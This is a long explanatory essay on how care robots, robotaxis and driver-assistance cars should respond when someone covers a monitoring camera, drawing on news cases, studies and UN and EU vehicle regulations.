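Alerting the user reveals nothing to anyone else unless visitors are in the room. In *For You, Not for Everyone*, Nilgar, Dietrich and Van Laerhoven (2026) had a robot tutor insult 40 adults' Japanese pronunciation and handwriting while a stranger sat about two metres away. The robot spoke the insults aloud to half of the adults, but for the other half it turned its body and screen away from the stranger, then displayed the same words silently. The second group rated the robot as more aware of privacy and more socially competent, though the evidence that they felt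 less embarrassed was inconclusive.

That robot used its camera to find the stranger. A care robot with a towel over its lens can't do that, so it should assume that somebody else may be listening. It could play a neutral sound and show the message on its screen, or speak the message if the user has poor eyesight and agreed to this during setup.

A contact the user chose comes next because the user has already decided what that person may learn. Nilgar and colleagues cite research on robot coaching in which people trusted a robot more, and found it more appropriate for the robot to share information with a human coach, when the user had approved it first. They conclude from this and other studies that familiarity alone doesn't make someone a suitable recipient. By extrapolation from coaching to care, this suggests that the woman with the towel should choose between her daughter and a neighbour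 herself. She may also want to limit the details, since a message that names the bathroom could reveal what the towel was meant to hide. A daughter who only has to phone doesn't need to know the room, although an ambulance crew would.

Some users may prefer that an alert go to the operator's staff, who are strangers. But a company keeps records that others can request. NPR reports that Google, whose parent company also owns Waymo, received nearly 290,000 government requests for user information in the first half of 2025, across all its platforms including Waymo. It disclosed some information in more than 80% of cases. Motor1's *Woman Gets In A Waymo* mentions at least nine search warrants for footage from Waymo's vehicles. A note that a rider "hid from the camera" could reach the police in the same way, long after everyone has forgotten that it was raining and the rider had hung up a coat.

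Staff can often respond by contacting the user directly. InsideEVs' *They Stopped the Music* describes a passenger who stuck her head and arm out of a Waymo's window. The music stopped, and she got a phone call. A covered cabin camera seems to warrant no more than that at first.

Employers and relatives whom the user didn't choose may know less about the situation than support staff, yet they have more power over the user. An employer can dismiss a driver, and a worried son can press his mother to move into a care home. A message to an employer should state whether the vehicle was moving. If the driver uncovers the lens before setting off, the employer may not need a message. A relative who relies on the fall checks needs to know that they are off, but not how often the user turns them off.

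Calls to the emergency services can delay help for other people. WIRED's *Emergency First Responders Say Waymos Are Getting Worse* reports that Carroll, a San Francisco official, warned city leaders that a high volume of calls about robotaxis could slow the response to "true life-and-death situations". She said that at least once, a 911 operator waited 53 minutes on Waymo's hotline.

Automatic calls about covered cameras could add many more. Waymo's *Advice Letter Summary Form* (2026) reports more than a million rides a month. Ma and colleagues reached a false-report rate of 2.5% on artificial security-camera clips. If software wrongly reported a cover on the same share of a million rides, it would generate 25,000 false reports a month, or more than 800 a day. Support staff could perhaps handle that many with an automatic message to the rider, but emergency services could not.

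### The San Mateo case

Police have to prepare for the worst thing a caller describes. On 6 July 2026, two 15-year-old boys were riding a Waymo through San Mateo, California. At about 2 p.m. the company's operations team called 911, according to Stumpf in *Don't Get Too Rowdy In A Waymo, Kids*. KTVU's *Teens detained in San Mateo after drinking alcohol, shooting toy guns* (2026) reports that Waymo told the police its inside camera showed the passengers, apparently drunk, firing what looked like a gun out of the window. Waymo said that the boys had raised and lowered a black firearm, passed it back and forth and hidden it from passers-by, and that the gun had recoiled.

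Waymo stopped the car in a shopping centre car park and told the boys it was having trouble. A police spokesperson called this "a ruse" that let officers get into position. About half a dozen officers ordered the boys out, searched the car and found an open container of alcohol and a toy gun that shoots soft water beads. 404 Media notes from a police photograph that somebody had painted over the toy. According to *Police detain 2 teens after a joy ride in a Waymo* (Ding, 2026), the police said the boys had been free to leave the car before officers arrived.

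Nobody was hurt. The police released the boys to their parents without charge, asked Waymo for the video from inside the car, and sent the case to the district attorney, who would decide whether to prosecute. The police also posted on Facebook: "Parents do you know where your teens are? @waymo does!" The post drew more than 150 comments, and some commenters questioned whether Waymo should have delivered teenagers to the police.

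It is still unclear how Waymo's staff came to be watching. The police told NPR that the company's systems had detected behaviour that triggered a safety response, while The Next Web's *A Waymo called the cops on two teens* (2026) attributes the detection to the car's remote monitors. Waymo did not reply to NPR or answer Ding's questions about how it had learned of the behaviour and whether it had told the boys why the car was stopping. It declined to comment to KTVU but sent its policy statements. According to those statements, support staff may occasionally watch live video "in more urgent circumstances", and Waymo may share data with law enforcement to protect riders and others.

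The privacy experts NPR interviewed differed on how much monitoring a robotaxi needs. Bruce Schneier accepts some supervision, noting that somebody would tell passengers having sex in the back of a taxi to stop. Alessandro Acquisti, a professor of information technology at MIT, said that laws on reporting and protection already apply to carriers such as Waymo, but he worries that companies might use those duties as a pretext for collecting identifiable data indiscriminately. He also doubts that passengers fully know how companies will use the recordings, and questions whether monitoring is necessary at all. Irina Raicu, who directs an internet ethics programme at Santa Clara University, sees an ethical grey area, partly because people alone in a car think they are in private.

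Waymo acted on behaviour it could see clearly on camera, so the case is no precedent for calling the police about a covered camera. If a scarf had covered the lens, staff would not have seen the drinking or the gun changing hands. They might still have heard about the gun from people outside, who could also see the boys. One bystander photographed them hanging out of the windows. But the dark picture would have added no evidence to such a report.

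A covered camera justifies a message on the car's screen, then a call to the cabin, and a call to the police only if something else points to danger. Waymo reported a toy as a firearm even with a clear picture. ABC News' *Waymo calls police on teens for drinking, shooting toy guns* (2026) reports that the police later warned that toy guns can frighten people "who don't get a good look", which may well include somebody watching by remote video. Staff have far less to go on when the camera is covered.

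The wording of the report also affected how the police arrived. Their spokesperson defended the "high-risk" stop by citing a call saying that people who might be intoxicated had fired a gun from a moving vehicle. Waymo could hardly have waited to find out whether the gun was real. But if its staff described a covered camera as possible criminal activity, officers might respond similarly to a passenger who had covered it to take a nap.

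Misleading the boys was easier to defend while Waymo believed they had a gun, but the ruse may also make riders doubt future alerts. The next time a car announces a fault, those who have read about the ruse may wonder whether the fault is real and whether the police are coming. If a company needs riders to believe the message "we can't see the cabin, are you all right?", it has good reason never to send a false one about a covered camera.

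### When a monitor goes dark at home

A covered camera in a bedroom probably means that somebody wants privacy, but it may also mean that the resident is in trouble. She might have grabbed a towel as she fell and pulled it down over the robot, or a visitor might have covered the lens before going through her purse. The picture is dark in each case, so the robot has to find out some other way whether she needs help.

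Yoon (2026), in *Ask Before It Tells*, describes a bedside robot called Nuni that questions the person before it alerts anyone. Nuni is an ordinary pan-and-tilt home camera on a nightstand. Its software looks for four signs of distress: clutching the chest, a headache, staggering and a possible collapse. When it detects one, it goes through these steps:

1. It displays a short question on a screen for 2.5 seconds.
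2. It waits 8 seconds for a response, such as a wave.
3. If none comes, it displays a second question for 2.5 seconds and waits another 8.
4. If there is still no response, it sends one alert, about 21 seconds after it detected the sign.

A valid response during either wait cancels the process. Yoon points out that confirming before alerting is established practice in fall detection. The paper adds tests of how well such a policy works when the software often misreads people.

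Yoon recorded 28 short clips of one actor from the robot's position, 16 showing distress, eight showing normal behaviour and four showing a wave. The best software worked mainly from the positions of the actor's joints and often misread the clips. It would have asked a question in 12 of the 16 distress clips and in two of the eight normal ones. It caught all four clips of staggering but only one of the four of chest-clutching, and would have asked nothing in the other three.

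Two other programs did much worse, although they had scored 97.7% and 94.8% on a standard collection of videos. From the nightstand, one would have asked a question in only two of the 16 distress clips, and the other in only three. A maker who relied on the standard scores would have had no warning.

Yoon tested the timing separately by feeding simulated events into the controller, which behaved as designed in all 13 trials and sent its alert after 21.65 seconds on average. Those trials bypassed the camera, the distress-recognition software and the delivery of the alert. No users took part, so the study doesn't show whether people would understand the questions, accept being asked twice or have enough time to answer. Yoon also didn't measure how often the robot would interrupt somebody over weeks of normal life, and eight normal clips from one actor are far too few to estimate that.

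The rules for answering look risky too. Nuni ignores a response while the question is still being displayed, so a person who waves at once has to wave again. It also treats a wave as a sign that all is well, so somebody lying on the floor and waving for help could cancel the alert, even if Nuni recognises the wave correctly. A robot should accept different answers for "I'm fine" and "help me", and ask again if it can't tell which one it received.

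Nuni's design includes a privacy state. When the user shows a palm, the camera turns to the wall and its lens retracts behind an eyelid-like mechanical shutter. This is meant to let people see for themselves that it isn't watching. The shutter probably matters more than the turn, since people in the survey by Windl and colleagues rated a physical cover far above a robot facing the wall. The tests didn't include this state.

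The privacy state ends after a set time, so the lens could open while the woman is still undressing. A short warning and an easy way to extend the time would help. The robot also can't see a fall while the shutter is closed or a towel covers the lens, so it has no sign of distress to ask about. Its question would have to depend on something else, such as how long the lens has been covered.

### Alert early or ask first?

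The question-first schedule adds only about 21 seconds, which is little compared with the time a daughter needs to drive over. Most of the delay is the wait before the robot asks anything. Suppose, with invented figures, that the woman covers the lens 1,000 times over a few years, and that on one of those occasions she falls and can't get up. On 50 harmless occasions she forgets the towel for more than 20 minutes, and on five of those she is asleep or in the shower and doesn't hear the robot.

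| Rule | Messages to the daughter | Share that involve a fall |
|---|---|---|
| Send a message whenever the lens is covered | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Send a message if it is still covered after 20 minutes | 51 | 2% |
| Ask after 20 minutes and send a message if there is no answer | 6 | 17% |

The first rule is the fastest, but the message would usually arrive before anything had happened, and a daughter who received 999 harmless messages would probably stop reading them. They would also give her a record of when her mother undresses. Asking first leaves six messages worth acting on, but the woman could lie on the floor for up to 20 minutes. She could choose a shorter limit and accept more questions. If she had agreed to radar as a substitute, the robot could ask as soon as she fell.

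Asking first works badly for people who can't answer. Someone may be unconscious or unable to speak after a stroke. A deaf person won't hear a spoken question, and a person on the floor may not be able to read a screen on the nightstand. A robot should ask in more than one way and accept a simple response, such as a knock. If a person with dementia often doesn't respond, the people responsible for her care may reasonably choose a shorter wait before the robot alerts someone.

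The meaning of a user's silence also depends on where they are. Some car safety ratings already require an emergency call when a driver stops responding, which is sensible because an awake driver has every reason to answer an alarm in a moving car. In a bathroom, a user may not answer simply because the shower is running, so the system should usually alert a chosen contact who can ring or knock, and call an ambulance first only if another sensor suggests a fall or the contact can't be reached.

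Assault is the hardest case for asking the user before alerting anyone. The attacker, who may have covered the camera, will hear a spoken question and can answer it for the victim. A message to the victim's phone is safer, although the attacker may have taken the phone. Waymo has added a prompt to its in-car screens that lets riders signal an urgent need for help, but an attacker in the next seat could see the victim press it.

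A robotaxi operator can reduce this danger by having a human agent call the cabin soon after the camera goes dark, if the rider hasn't answered the on-screen message. If the agent hears shouting, they have grounds to call the police, which the covered lens alone didn't give them. A frightened passenger may still say that everything is fine, so the operator could let riders choose a code word for distress when they open an account. In a home, the woman could agree on one with her daughter.

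However an alert is sent, the user should know that somebody has received it. In the original proposal for Nuni, the robot says "I've told them. I'll stay with you" after sending its alert, although the version Yoon tested had no speech. A woman who had only fallen asleep would also need a way to send a correction before her daughter set out to check on her.

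## How can each rule be exploited?

If a robotaxi stops whenever somebody covers an outside camera, anyone who can reach the camera can stop the car. The other responses have the same weakness, because anyone who can cover a sensor can trigger them for purposes the designers never intended.

### Stopping a car from the street

In July 2023, a group of San Francisco activists called Safe Street Rebel disabled robotaxis by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. KQED describes two masked people running up to a driverless car and leaving a cone on it, after which the car stayed where it was. The disabled cars were stuck until a technician reset them, according to KSL TV's *San Francisco activists use orange cones to thwart robotaxis*. Mission Local reports that the group stopped a Waymo and a car from Cruise, then a rival company, within 45 minutes one evening. In the activists' experience,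 company teams could arrive in as little as ten minutes.

The activists complained that the cars blocked buses and emergency vehicles, and state officials were about to decide whether to let both companies expand. Their video asked people to choose empty cars, according to Fortune (2023), but someone with worse intentions could choose an occupied one.

Tangermann (2026), in *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones*, writes that cones obstruct the cameras of Waymo's cars, but also that the cars treat cones as marking no-go zones. Either way, the cars stop because something seems wrong outside, much as they do when someone tampers with their external sensors. The cone protests therefore suggest how people might exploit this stopping rule, but placing a cone isn't quite the same as covering a sensor, and the protests don't show how a car reacts to tape.

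Traffic cones could still block Waymo cars in Denver in late 2026. Stumpf reports in *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* that police believe one man has egged the cars about 30 times since the service opened in September. He blocks them with his Toyota and cones. The police have pictures of him and know which company owns his car, but the district attorney's office said it didn't believe he had committed a crime, because he had caused no damage. Waymo disagrees, citing cleaning costs of up to $2,000 and cars it had to take out of service. Tangermann reports that officials are still looking for a legal way to stop him.

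A simple model shows why recording him hasn't been enough. Let *b* be what somebody gains by stopping a car, *p* the chance that the police identify them and *F* the penalty. Stopping the car is worthwhile if

*b* > *p* × *F*.

Adding cameras raises *p*, but the right-hand side stays at zero if *F* is zero. Lawmakers could raise *F*. Waymo can lower *b* by getting its cars moving again sooner, which would also help everyone stuck behind them.

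### When the stopped car has a passenger

Four Waymo passengers, three of them women, described harassment or threats in The Washington Post's *Users of robot taxis in San Francisco targeted* (2024). A man on foot blocked the car of one passenger, Amina. A second man joined him, and the two demanded her phone number, KQED reports. The car did not move while they stood there. Another man knocked on a passenger's window at a red light and flashed what looked like a knife. Waymo told the Post that such incidents are extremely rare.

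*Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) summarises Sherman Watson's account of a worse attack in May 2026. Two vandals shattered the windscreen while he sat in the front passenger seat. For about ten minutes he couldn't sound the horn or get support staff to move the car. Waymo later refused to give him the video.

None of these attackers needed to cover a sensor, but doing so might have left the passengers worse off. When Amina called support, the agent had already seen the men through the car's cameras, and tape over the cameras could have prevented that. Tape could also keep a car stopped without anyone staying to block it.

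The car can sometimes detect that its passengers aren't responsible. If an outside camera goes dark while everyone in the cabin is wearing a seat belt, somebody or something outside probably covered it. The company should then assume the passengers may need help. If the cabin camera goes dark, a message on the screen is enough at first. This distinction doesn't work if the tape was applied before the ride or if a passenger has an accomplice outside.

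Staff could also let the car drive a threatened passenger away before it stops for good. Suppose, with invented figures, that an attack carries a 1 in 1,000 risk of serious injury per minute. Staying for ten minutes would carry a risk of about 1 in 100. If driving slowly with one camera covered adds a risk of 1 in 10,000 per minute, and a busy street is two minutes away, leaving carries a risk of 1 in 5,000, which is one-fiftieth as high. But some of that risk falls on pedestrians who have nothing to do with the attack, so the car should leave slowly and only in a direction it can still see.

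This wouldn't have helped Amina, since the men were standing in the way. The safety engineer Phil Koopman told the Post that passengers can't command a car to break the rules of the road, for example by driving at somebody in self-defence. That limit seems right, because an aggressive passenger could give the same command.

Sometimes the passenger needs the car to keep going, but to a different place. Stephanie, another of the Post's interviewees, was riding home with her sister when several young men followed them in a car, honking and shouting. She didn't know how to change the robotaxi's path, and she recalled a 911 dispatcher saying they couldn't send a police car to a moving vehicle. Waymo says that riders and support agents can change the destination, although agents can't choose the route. An agent could have sent the car to a busy, well-lit place and told the police where to meet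 it. Police1's *Waymo calls cops on passengers, delivers them to Calif. police* (2026) notes that the car in the San Mateo case waited for the police in a car park, so the company can evidently arrange something like this.

### Drivers who prefer the weaker check

A degraded mode gives drivers a reason to cover the camera if the remaining check is easier to satisfy. If the car checks only the steering wheel when the camera is blocked, a driver who wants to read messages can tape over the lens and keep a hand on the wheel. The fallback was meant for drivers with sun on their faces, but drivers who cover the camera on purpose benefit more from it.

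To remove this incentive, the maker has to ensure that covering the lens doesn't let a driver pay less attention without being caught. The most direct way is to switch off the automatic steering. A maker that wants to keep the steering available on days with low sun could instead limit how often the car accepts the weaker check.

Suppose glare or dirt blocks an ordinary driver's camera on 1 drive in 100, independently each time, and the car withdraws automatic steering once the camera has been blocked on 5 of the last 50 drives. A driver who keeps the lens taped over reaches the limit on the fifth drive. For an ordinary driver, the chance of at least 5 blocked drives in a given 50 is about 1 in 7,000.

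The assumption of independence is optimistic, because someone who drives east to work every morning may have the sun on the camera for weeks and would lose steering assistance almost as fast as the driver with the tape. The car should therefore warn the driver as the limit approaches and suggest an inspection, which would find tape or a badly placed camera. The maker also has to decide whether to set a limit for each driver profile or for the whole car. The driver with the tape can avoid a profile limit by creating a new profile, but under a shared limit, the whole family would lose steering assistance because of one member's tape.

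Limits on how often a sensor may be covered make sense only when the person who covers it gains from doing so. A robotaxi company that closed accounts after several stops for covered outside cameras would punish passengers whom other people had targeted. A limit on how often a care robot's user may cover its camera would leave her with fewer chances for privacy each time she covered it.

### Alerts that reach the wrong person

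An alert can reach the person a user is hiding from. Suppose a woman covers a home robot's camera so she can phone a women's refuge. If her partner owns the account and the robot notifies the owner, her partner learns within seconds that she wants to do something unseen.

This hazard already exists in cars. The California Legislature's *SB-1394 Access to connected vehicle service* (2024) finds that abusive partners use car apps to follow survivors' movements, lock the doors, honk the horn and record video and sound. The person in the car may not know that it has an app. The Consumer Federation of California's *CFC co-sponsored bill protecting domestic violence survivors from tracking in their cars* describes a woman who sued Tesla and lost because the court found that her husband "had a right" to use the car's technology. The bill's sponsors told a state senate committee that carmakers routinely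 refused survivors' requests to cut off an abuser's access, according to The Markup's *Car tracking can enable domestic abuse* (2024).

California's law gives survivors two ways to end the access. The first is to ask the carmaker, which must cut off the other person within two business days of receiving the car's identification number and proof that the survivor legally possesses the car. In *SB 1394* (2024), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection worried that two days was too long for someone who needed the car to escape immediate danger.

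The second is a control inside the car that turns off location tracking immediately. It must not require an app or a password, though the carmaker may ask for the mobile number linked to the account. Only a driver inside the car can turn tracking back on, and the account holder must not receive a notification that tracking is off.

Few drivers may have that control yet. According to the 2026 amendment in GovBuddy's *SB 719* (2026), carmakers have until July 2027 to add it to cars of the 2027 model year or older. They must add it to models from 2028 to 2030 as soon as practicable after the sale, and every car from the 2031 model year must have it. They can omit it from models from before 2031 if adding it is technologically infeasible. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Automakers Warn Vehicle Sales in California at Risk* (2026) argued for the delay, saying that carmakers begin developing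 a car seven or eight years before it reaches the road and that the online request process was already working.

The amendment also narrowed the ban on notifications. The 2024 law had barred sending them to account holders, carmakers and outside service providers, but the new version covers only account holders. The information could still reach the abuser if a carmaker or service provider were careless with it.

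New York has a similar two-day process but requires the driver to state in writing that they are a victim of domestic violence. The New York State Senate's *Connected vehicle service; domestic violence victims* (2025) sets a penalty of up to $500 per violation, which seems small for a carmaker. Connecticut created a similar process in 2025, according to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *Public Act Summary* (2025). In 2026 a US House committee advanced a bill that includes connected-car privacy for survivors, according to Ratchet+Wrench's *House Advances Motor Vehicle Modernization Act of 2026 for Full Vote*.

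An abuser might also exploit the request process. California accepts a car's title as proof of possession, and a court order overrides a joint title. If both partners' names are on the title and no court has ruled, the abuser could perhaps apply first and cut off the survivor. EFF, a digital rights group, thought the California bill, as introduced, avoided giving abusers new ways to harass people. In New York, an abuser would at least have to lie to the carmaker in a written statement.

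California's in-car control covers only location, so a survivor who wants to stop a cabin camera immediately may still need to tape over it. Switching off location can also give her away, because the account holder gets no message but may open the app and find the location missing. The account holder would learn less from this if the app showed the same "unavailable" notice for a weak signal, a flat battery and a deliberate switch-off.

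The ban on notifications would be a good default for home robots, although the California law doesn't cover them. The exception would be a contact the user chose, and she should be able to change her mind without that person finding out. But a nephew who is taking her money could make himself the contact while she is asleep. The robot should ask her to confirm any change, and ask again a few days later in case he was standing beside her the first time.

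Alerts can also reach responders who aren't needed. NPR reported that the boys in San Mateo unintentionally drew the police with a toy gun. If a covered lens were enough to summon help, a prankster could bring a patrol car with a scarf, and a child with a tea towel could send an ambulance to her grandmother's house. Requiring a second sign of danger makes both less likely, though a determined hoaxer can fake that too. After several false alarms from the same home, a responder could phone before setting out, but should still go if nobody answers.

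### What goes unseen when the system carries on

A system that carries on normally when someone covers its monitoring sensor protects privacy, but it also lets an attacker hide what they are doing. *Waymo Calls Cops on Passengers With Assault Rifle* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Waymo called the police in September 2026 after noticing that two passengers had an assault rifle in the car. If the passengers had covered the cabin camera, the company might not have noticed. A visitor could similarly cover a care robot's lens before taking money from a drawer.

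Banning camera covers would do little about this, since someone willing to commit assault will hardly be put off by losing an account. A way for the victim to get help without the camera would be more useful. A passenger could call support from their phone, and an older person could wear a call button.

To help trace thefts, the robot could log when somebody covers the lens, without saving any pictures. If the woman finds money missing on Friday, the log might show that the lens was dark for ten minutes during Tuesday's visit. That wouldn't prove who took the money, but it would give her somewhere to start. But a controlling partner could read the same log to find out when she wanted privacy. A woman who lives alone could reasonably turn it on. In a home shared by a couple, it should be off by default, even though some thefts will then be harder to trace.

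### Should the rules be public?

Honest users need to know the rules. A driver who knows that the car won't steer with its lens covered can remove the tape before joining the motorway, and a woman who knows that covering the sensor with a towel pauses fall checks can sit down before she undresses. But an attacker can use the same information to decide what to cover and predict how the system will respond.

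Keeping the rules secret would inconvenience honest users more than attackers. An attacker can work out the rules by experimenting, which is easy to do with robotaxis. During a Washington Post reporter's test ride through Golden Gate Park, laughing cyclists held up the car by weaving in and out of the lane ahead. The man in Denver has had about 30 attempts. An honest user may encounter a covered sensor only once, perhaps at night on an unfamiliar road, with no chance to practise.

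Cryptographers have long assumed that an attacker knows how a system works, and they keep only a key secret. Makers can do the same by publishing the rule but hiding a detail that changes, such as a code word agreed between a passenger and the operator, or the timing of a check.

Suppose a driver has covered the camera that watches them, and the car instead asks them to nudge the wheel exactly once a minute. The driver can look at a phone for ten seconds after each request without missing one. If the requests come at random moments that average one a minute, there is about a 15% chance that one appears during any ten-second glance (1 − e^(−10/60)). Over ten such glances, the chance of at least one appearing rises to about 81%. The driver may still notice a request in time by glancing up, or hear it if it comes with a sound, so random timing makes the wheel check harder to cheat but still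 weaker than a camera.

The same division could work for robotaxis. An operator can announce that it will help threatened passengers get away, so that they know to ask, but not publish where the car will take them.

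## How can the right behaviour be specified?

Makers have to decide exactly what a rule requires before they can publish it. Regulators have already written part of the rule for cameras that watch the driver.

### What UN Regulation 171 requires

*UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from the UN's Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), sets safety requirements for partial driving automation. Countries that apply the regulation approve a new vehicle model only if it complies.

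The system has to check both the driver's hands and the driver's eyes. It may start assisting only when it is "able to monitor the driver's potential disengagement", which seems to keep it off if tape already covers the camera. A manufacturer could argue that a steering wheel sensor also monitors the driver. That argument looks weak, but the text doesn't explicitly require both checks to be working when the driver turns the system on.

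If the driver covers the camera while the car is moving, any of three provisions could apply:

- A blocked sensor counts as a failure if it affects safe operation. The system must then safely end the assistance that depends on it, gradually if possible.
- Being able to monitor the driver is a precondition for assisting. When a precondition lapses, the system must stop controlling the car "in a safe and timely manner".
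- If the check on the driver's eyes is "temporarily unavailable", the system must not take the car out of its lane. This implies that it may go on steering within the lane.

The regulation doesn't define "temporarily" or distinguish tape from glare. Three seconds of low sun must count as temporary and two hours of tape surely doesn't, so the maker has to set a limit in between and defend it to the approval authority.

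The regulation's deadlines show how much protection the camera adds. When a driver looks away, the car has 5 seconds to ask them to look back and another 3 to make a stronger request. If the driver still doesn't look back, the car must begin an emergency response within another 10 seconds, at most 18 seconds after the driver looked away, and bring itself to a safe stop.

With the camera covered, the car can react only when the driver's hands are off the wheel. The first request comes after 5 seconds, the stronger one up to 10 seconds later, and the emergency response up to 10 seconds after that, so the emergency response can come as late as 25 seconds after the driver lets go. At 110 km/h, the car travels about 210 metres in the extra 7 seconds. A driver who falls asleep with a hand on the wheel triggers none of these deadlines. For such cases the regulation imposes only a general duty to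 assess drivers who make no input for a long time.

The car must also block the system for the rest of the drive if the driver's inattention has set off more than one emergency response. Repeatedly covering the camera doesn't count towards this, so the maker would have to add any limit on drives with the camera covered.

### Why the 2026 amendments make the camera matter more

A second series of amendments to UN Regulation 171 would let cars themselves begin manoeuvres such as overtaking on more kinds of road, and strengthen driver monitoring. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026), an entry on a website that tracks vehicle rules, says a UN working party approved the draft in January and sent it for a vote in June. UN News (2026) reports that the June session amended roughly 90 vehicle regulations, but does not name Regulation 171. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a further draft would allow hands-free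 driving at up to 130 km/h on "highway-like" roads.

When drivers are allowed to take their hands off the wheel, a wheel sensor has nothing to detect, so covering the camera removes the main check on their attention until the car next prompts them to hold the wheel. Even an uncovered camera can miss distraction. ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026), from a European road safety group, objects that a driver can look at the road while thinking about something else.

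Norway's representative welcomed the better monitoring but feared that hands-free driving would bring these systems too close to full automation. China's representative asked whether anyone had evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough. The chair of the group that drafted the changes replied that each series adds new uses and isn't meant to repair faults in the last one, but that doesn't really answer the question. Changes proposed in May to the original text would revise how a system judges where the driver is looking, but GlobalAutoRegs lists no changes to the paragraph on a check being temporarily unavailable.

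The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the American carmakers' trade association, recommends a simpler principle, that nobody should be able to disable driver monitoring while a Level 2 feature is on. Software can't prevent a driver from taping over a sensor, so in practice the feature has to shut off safely when monitoring stops.

### The EU's distraction-warning rules

Different rules apply when a driver steers without assistance. Since 7 July 2026, every new car, lorry and bus sold in the EU has needed a system that detects visual distraction, according to Evertiq's *Nya EU-krav gör förarövervakning obligatorisk i alla nya fordon* (2026). Shu (2026) points out in *EU mandates driver distraction alerts in new cars* that this makes cabin cameras and sensors critical safety equipment.

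The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/* (2023) set out the technical requirements. At 50 km/h or more, the system must normally warn a driver who has looked down for 3.5 seconds, for example at a phone in their lap. If the sensor has a "non-temporary" blockage, the car must display a constant failure warning. It must recognise a blockage at least when the sensor measures no light.

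Black tape meets that description, but a thin white cloth may not, because it lets light through while hiding the driver's face. The maker might then treat the loss as a temporary failure, for which a paragraph in the owner's manual can be enough. The annexes don't define "temporary" either. In a 2024 draft, Euro NCAP avoids the word and classes a monitoring system as degraded when one of its subsystems becomes fully unavailable.

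The annexes require only the warning, so the driver can keep driving at any speed. This is consistent with the rule that drivers may switch the feature off until they next start the car. But the maker can choose whether the switch turns off the whole system or only the warnings. If it turns off only the warnings, a driver who presses it for privacy still has a working camera pointed at them, and covering the lens with tape would protect their privacy better.

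The annexes limit what the camera may be used for. The system must work without identifying anyone, which rules out face recognition but still allows a camera. It may not continuously record or keep any data beyond what it needs to function, and that data must stay within a "closed-loop system". The annexes give no maximum storage time and don't specify whether a log of covered lenses counts as necessary. Because the system can't recognise faces, it can't identify which family member applied the tape.

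Both sets of rules can apply on the same drive. The distraction warning may switch off while a Level 2 system with its own monitoring is steering. If tape over the monitoring camera makes the system stop steering, the distraction warning must come back on. It probably uses the same camera, so the driver gets a failure light instead of protection.

These gaps may spread beyond Europe. In March 2026, countries voted 35 to 0 for a UN regulation based on the EU rules, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems*.

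### Is covering a lens misuse?

Regulation 171 requires makers to guard against "reasonably foreseeable misuse by the driver" but doesn't define misuse. Engineering standards define it, but they differ on how they treat deliberate acts.

ISO 21448, a 2022 standard for road vehicles, covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken but the design is inadequate, such as when low sun dazzles a camera. It defines misuse as use in a way the maker didn't intend, and requires makers to consider misuse they can reasonably foresee. It excludes deliberate actions that clearly violate the intended use, which it calls feature abuse. A carmaker could classify tape over the cabin camera as abuse and leave it out of the analysis, but that would be a poor reason to ignore it, because many drivers who use tape want privacy and aren't trying to defeat a safety check. The approval authority can still ask about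 tape under Regulation 171.

UL 4600, a safety standard whose development Phil Koopman led, covers vehicles that drive without human supervision, such as robotaxis. It requires a company to write a *safety case*, an argument backed by evidence that the vehicle is acceptably safe. It also lists topics the argument must address, including misuse and sensor problems. The standard doesn't prescribe a response to a covered camera, but a company that relied on a rule against covering cameras would need evidence that riders obey it, or that the ride is still safe when they don't.

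The nearest standard for care robots is ISO 13482, whose 2014 edition covers personal care robots. It builds on a general machinery standard, ISO 12100, which defines foreseeable misuse as unintended use that results from "readily predictable human behaviour". Hanging a towel over a camera before undressing is readily predictable, so it would count as foreseeable misuse.

All of these definitions depend on what the maker intended, so the maker partly decides whether covering a lens for privacy is misuse. If the robot comes with a shutter, closing it is normal use, and the maker has to show that the robot is safe with the shutter closed. If there is no shutter, the woman's use of a towel meets the definition of misuse, even though she has the same reason for covering the lens. Calling it misuse doesn't mean she is at fault, since the maker has to plan for foreseeable misuse. The maker would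 need a plan even if the manual forbade towels, because she would probably use one anyway.

### A specification for the care robot

None of these rules is detailed enough to program a care robot. A usable specification lists the robot's *states* (the conditions it can be in) and, for each one, what starts it, what the robot does and what ends it.

In the example below, the woman has agreed to a radar that detects only whether someone is lying on the floor, and she has chosen her daughter as her contact. The times are illustrative, and she could change most of them.

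| State | Starts when | What the robot does | Ends when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | The user ends privacy mode, or uncovers the lens after saying she didn't mean to cover it | Performs all functions | Something covers the lens |
| Safe finish | The lens goes dark while the robot is supporting a person or carrying something | Lowers the person or puts the object down, using its other sensors | Nothing depends on the arm |
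| Unexplained cover | The lens stays dark for 2 seconds with the shutter open and the arm free | Stops recording, tells the user and asks whether to leave the cover on | She answers, or 60 seconds pass |
| Privacy mode | The shutter closes, the user says "leave it", or she doesn't answer | Keeps the camera off, shows a sign and records and sends nothing | The user ends it, or a check is due |
| Welfare check | The radar shows someone on the floor, or the timer runs out | Asks if she is all right, then asks again after 30 seconds | She answers, or 30 more seconds pass |
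| Alert | The user asks for help or answers neither question | Sends the agreed message to her daughter and tells the user | Somebody confirms that the user is safe |

After a welfare check or an alert, the robot returns to privacy mode unless the woman has turned that mode off. It listens for answers to its own questions but stores no audio.

The two-second wait prevents a passing hand from setting off a message. Regulation 171 similarly tells carmakers to avoid rapid switching between modes.

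The timer normally runs for 20 minutes, but this drops to 5 if the woman doesn't answer when the lens first goes dark. Someone who has just hung up a towel is usually awake and close by, so her silence then is more worrying than silence 20 minutes later. The radar would probably detect a fall, but a user who had declined the radar would depend on the timer.

When the timer runs out, the robot asks a question but, unlike Yoon's bedside robot, stays in privacy mode, since the woman may still be undressed. For the same reason, it stays in privacy mode if a towel slips off, and after a power cut it must restart in the mode it was in before.

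Regulation 171 also has a useful wording convention. It uses "shall" for things a system must always do, "shall aim to" where circumstances may prevent success, and "shall be designed to" where an assessor can judge the design more easily than the performance. Under this convention, the robot *shall* keep its camera off in privacy mode, because it controls the camera, and *shall aim to* detect every towel, because it may miss some.

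Sometimes two rules require incompatible actions, so the specification also needs an order of precedence:

1. Don't injure anyone by moving, stopping or letting go.
2. Send the agreed message when the user may need rescue.
3. Keep to privacy mode.
4. Finish the task the user asked for.

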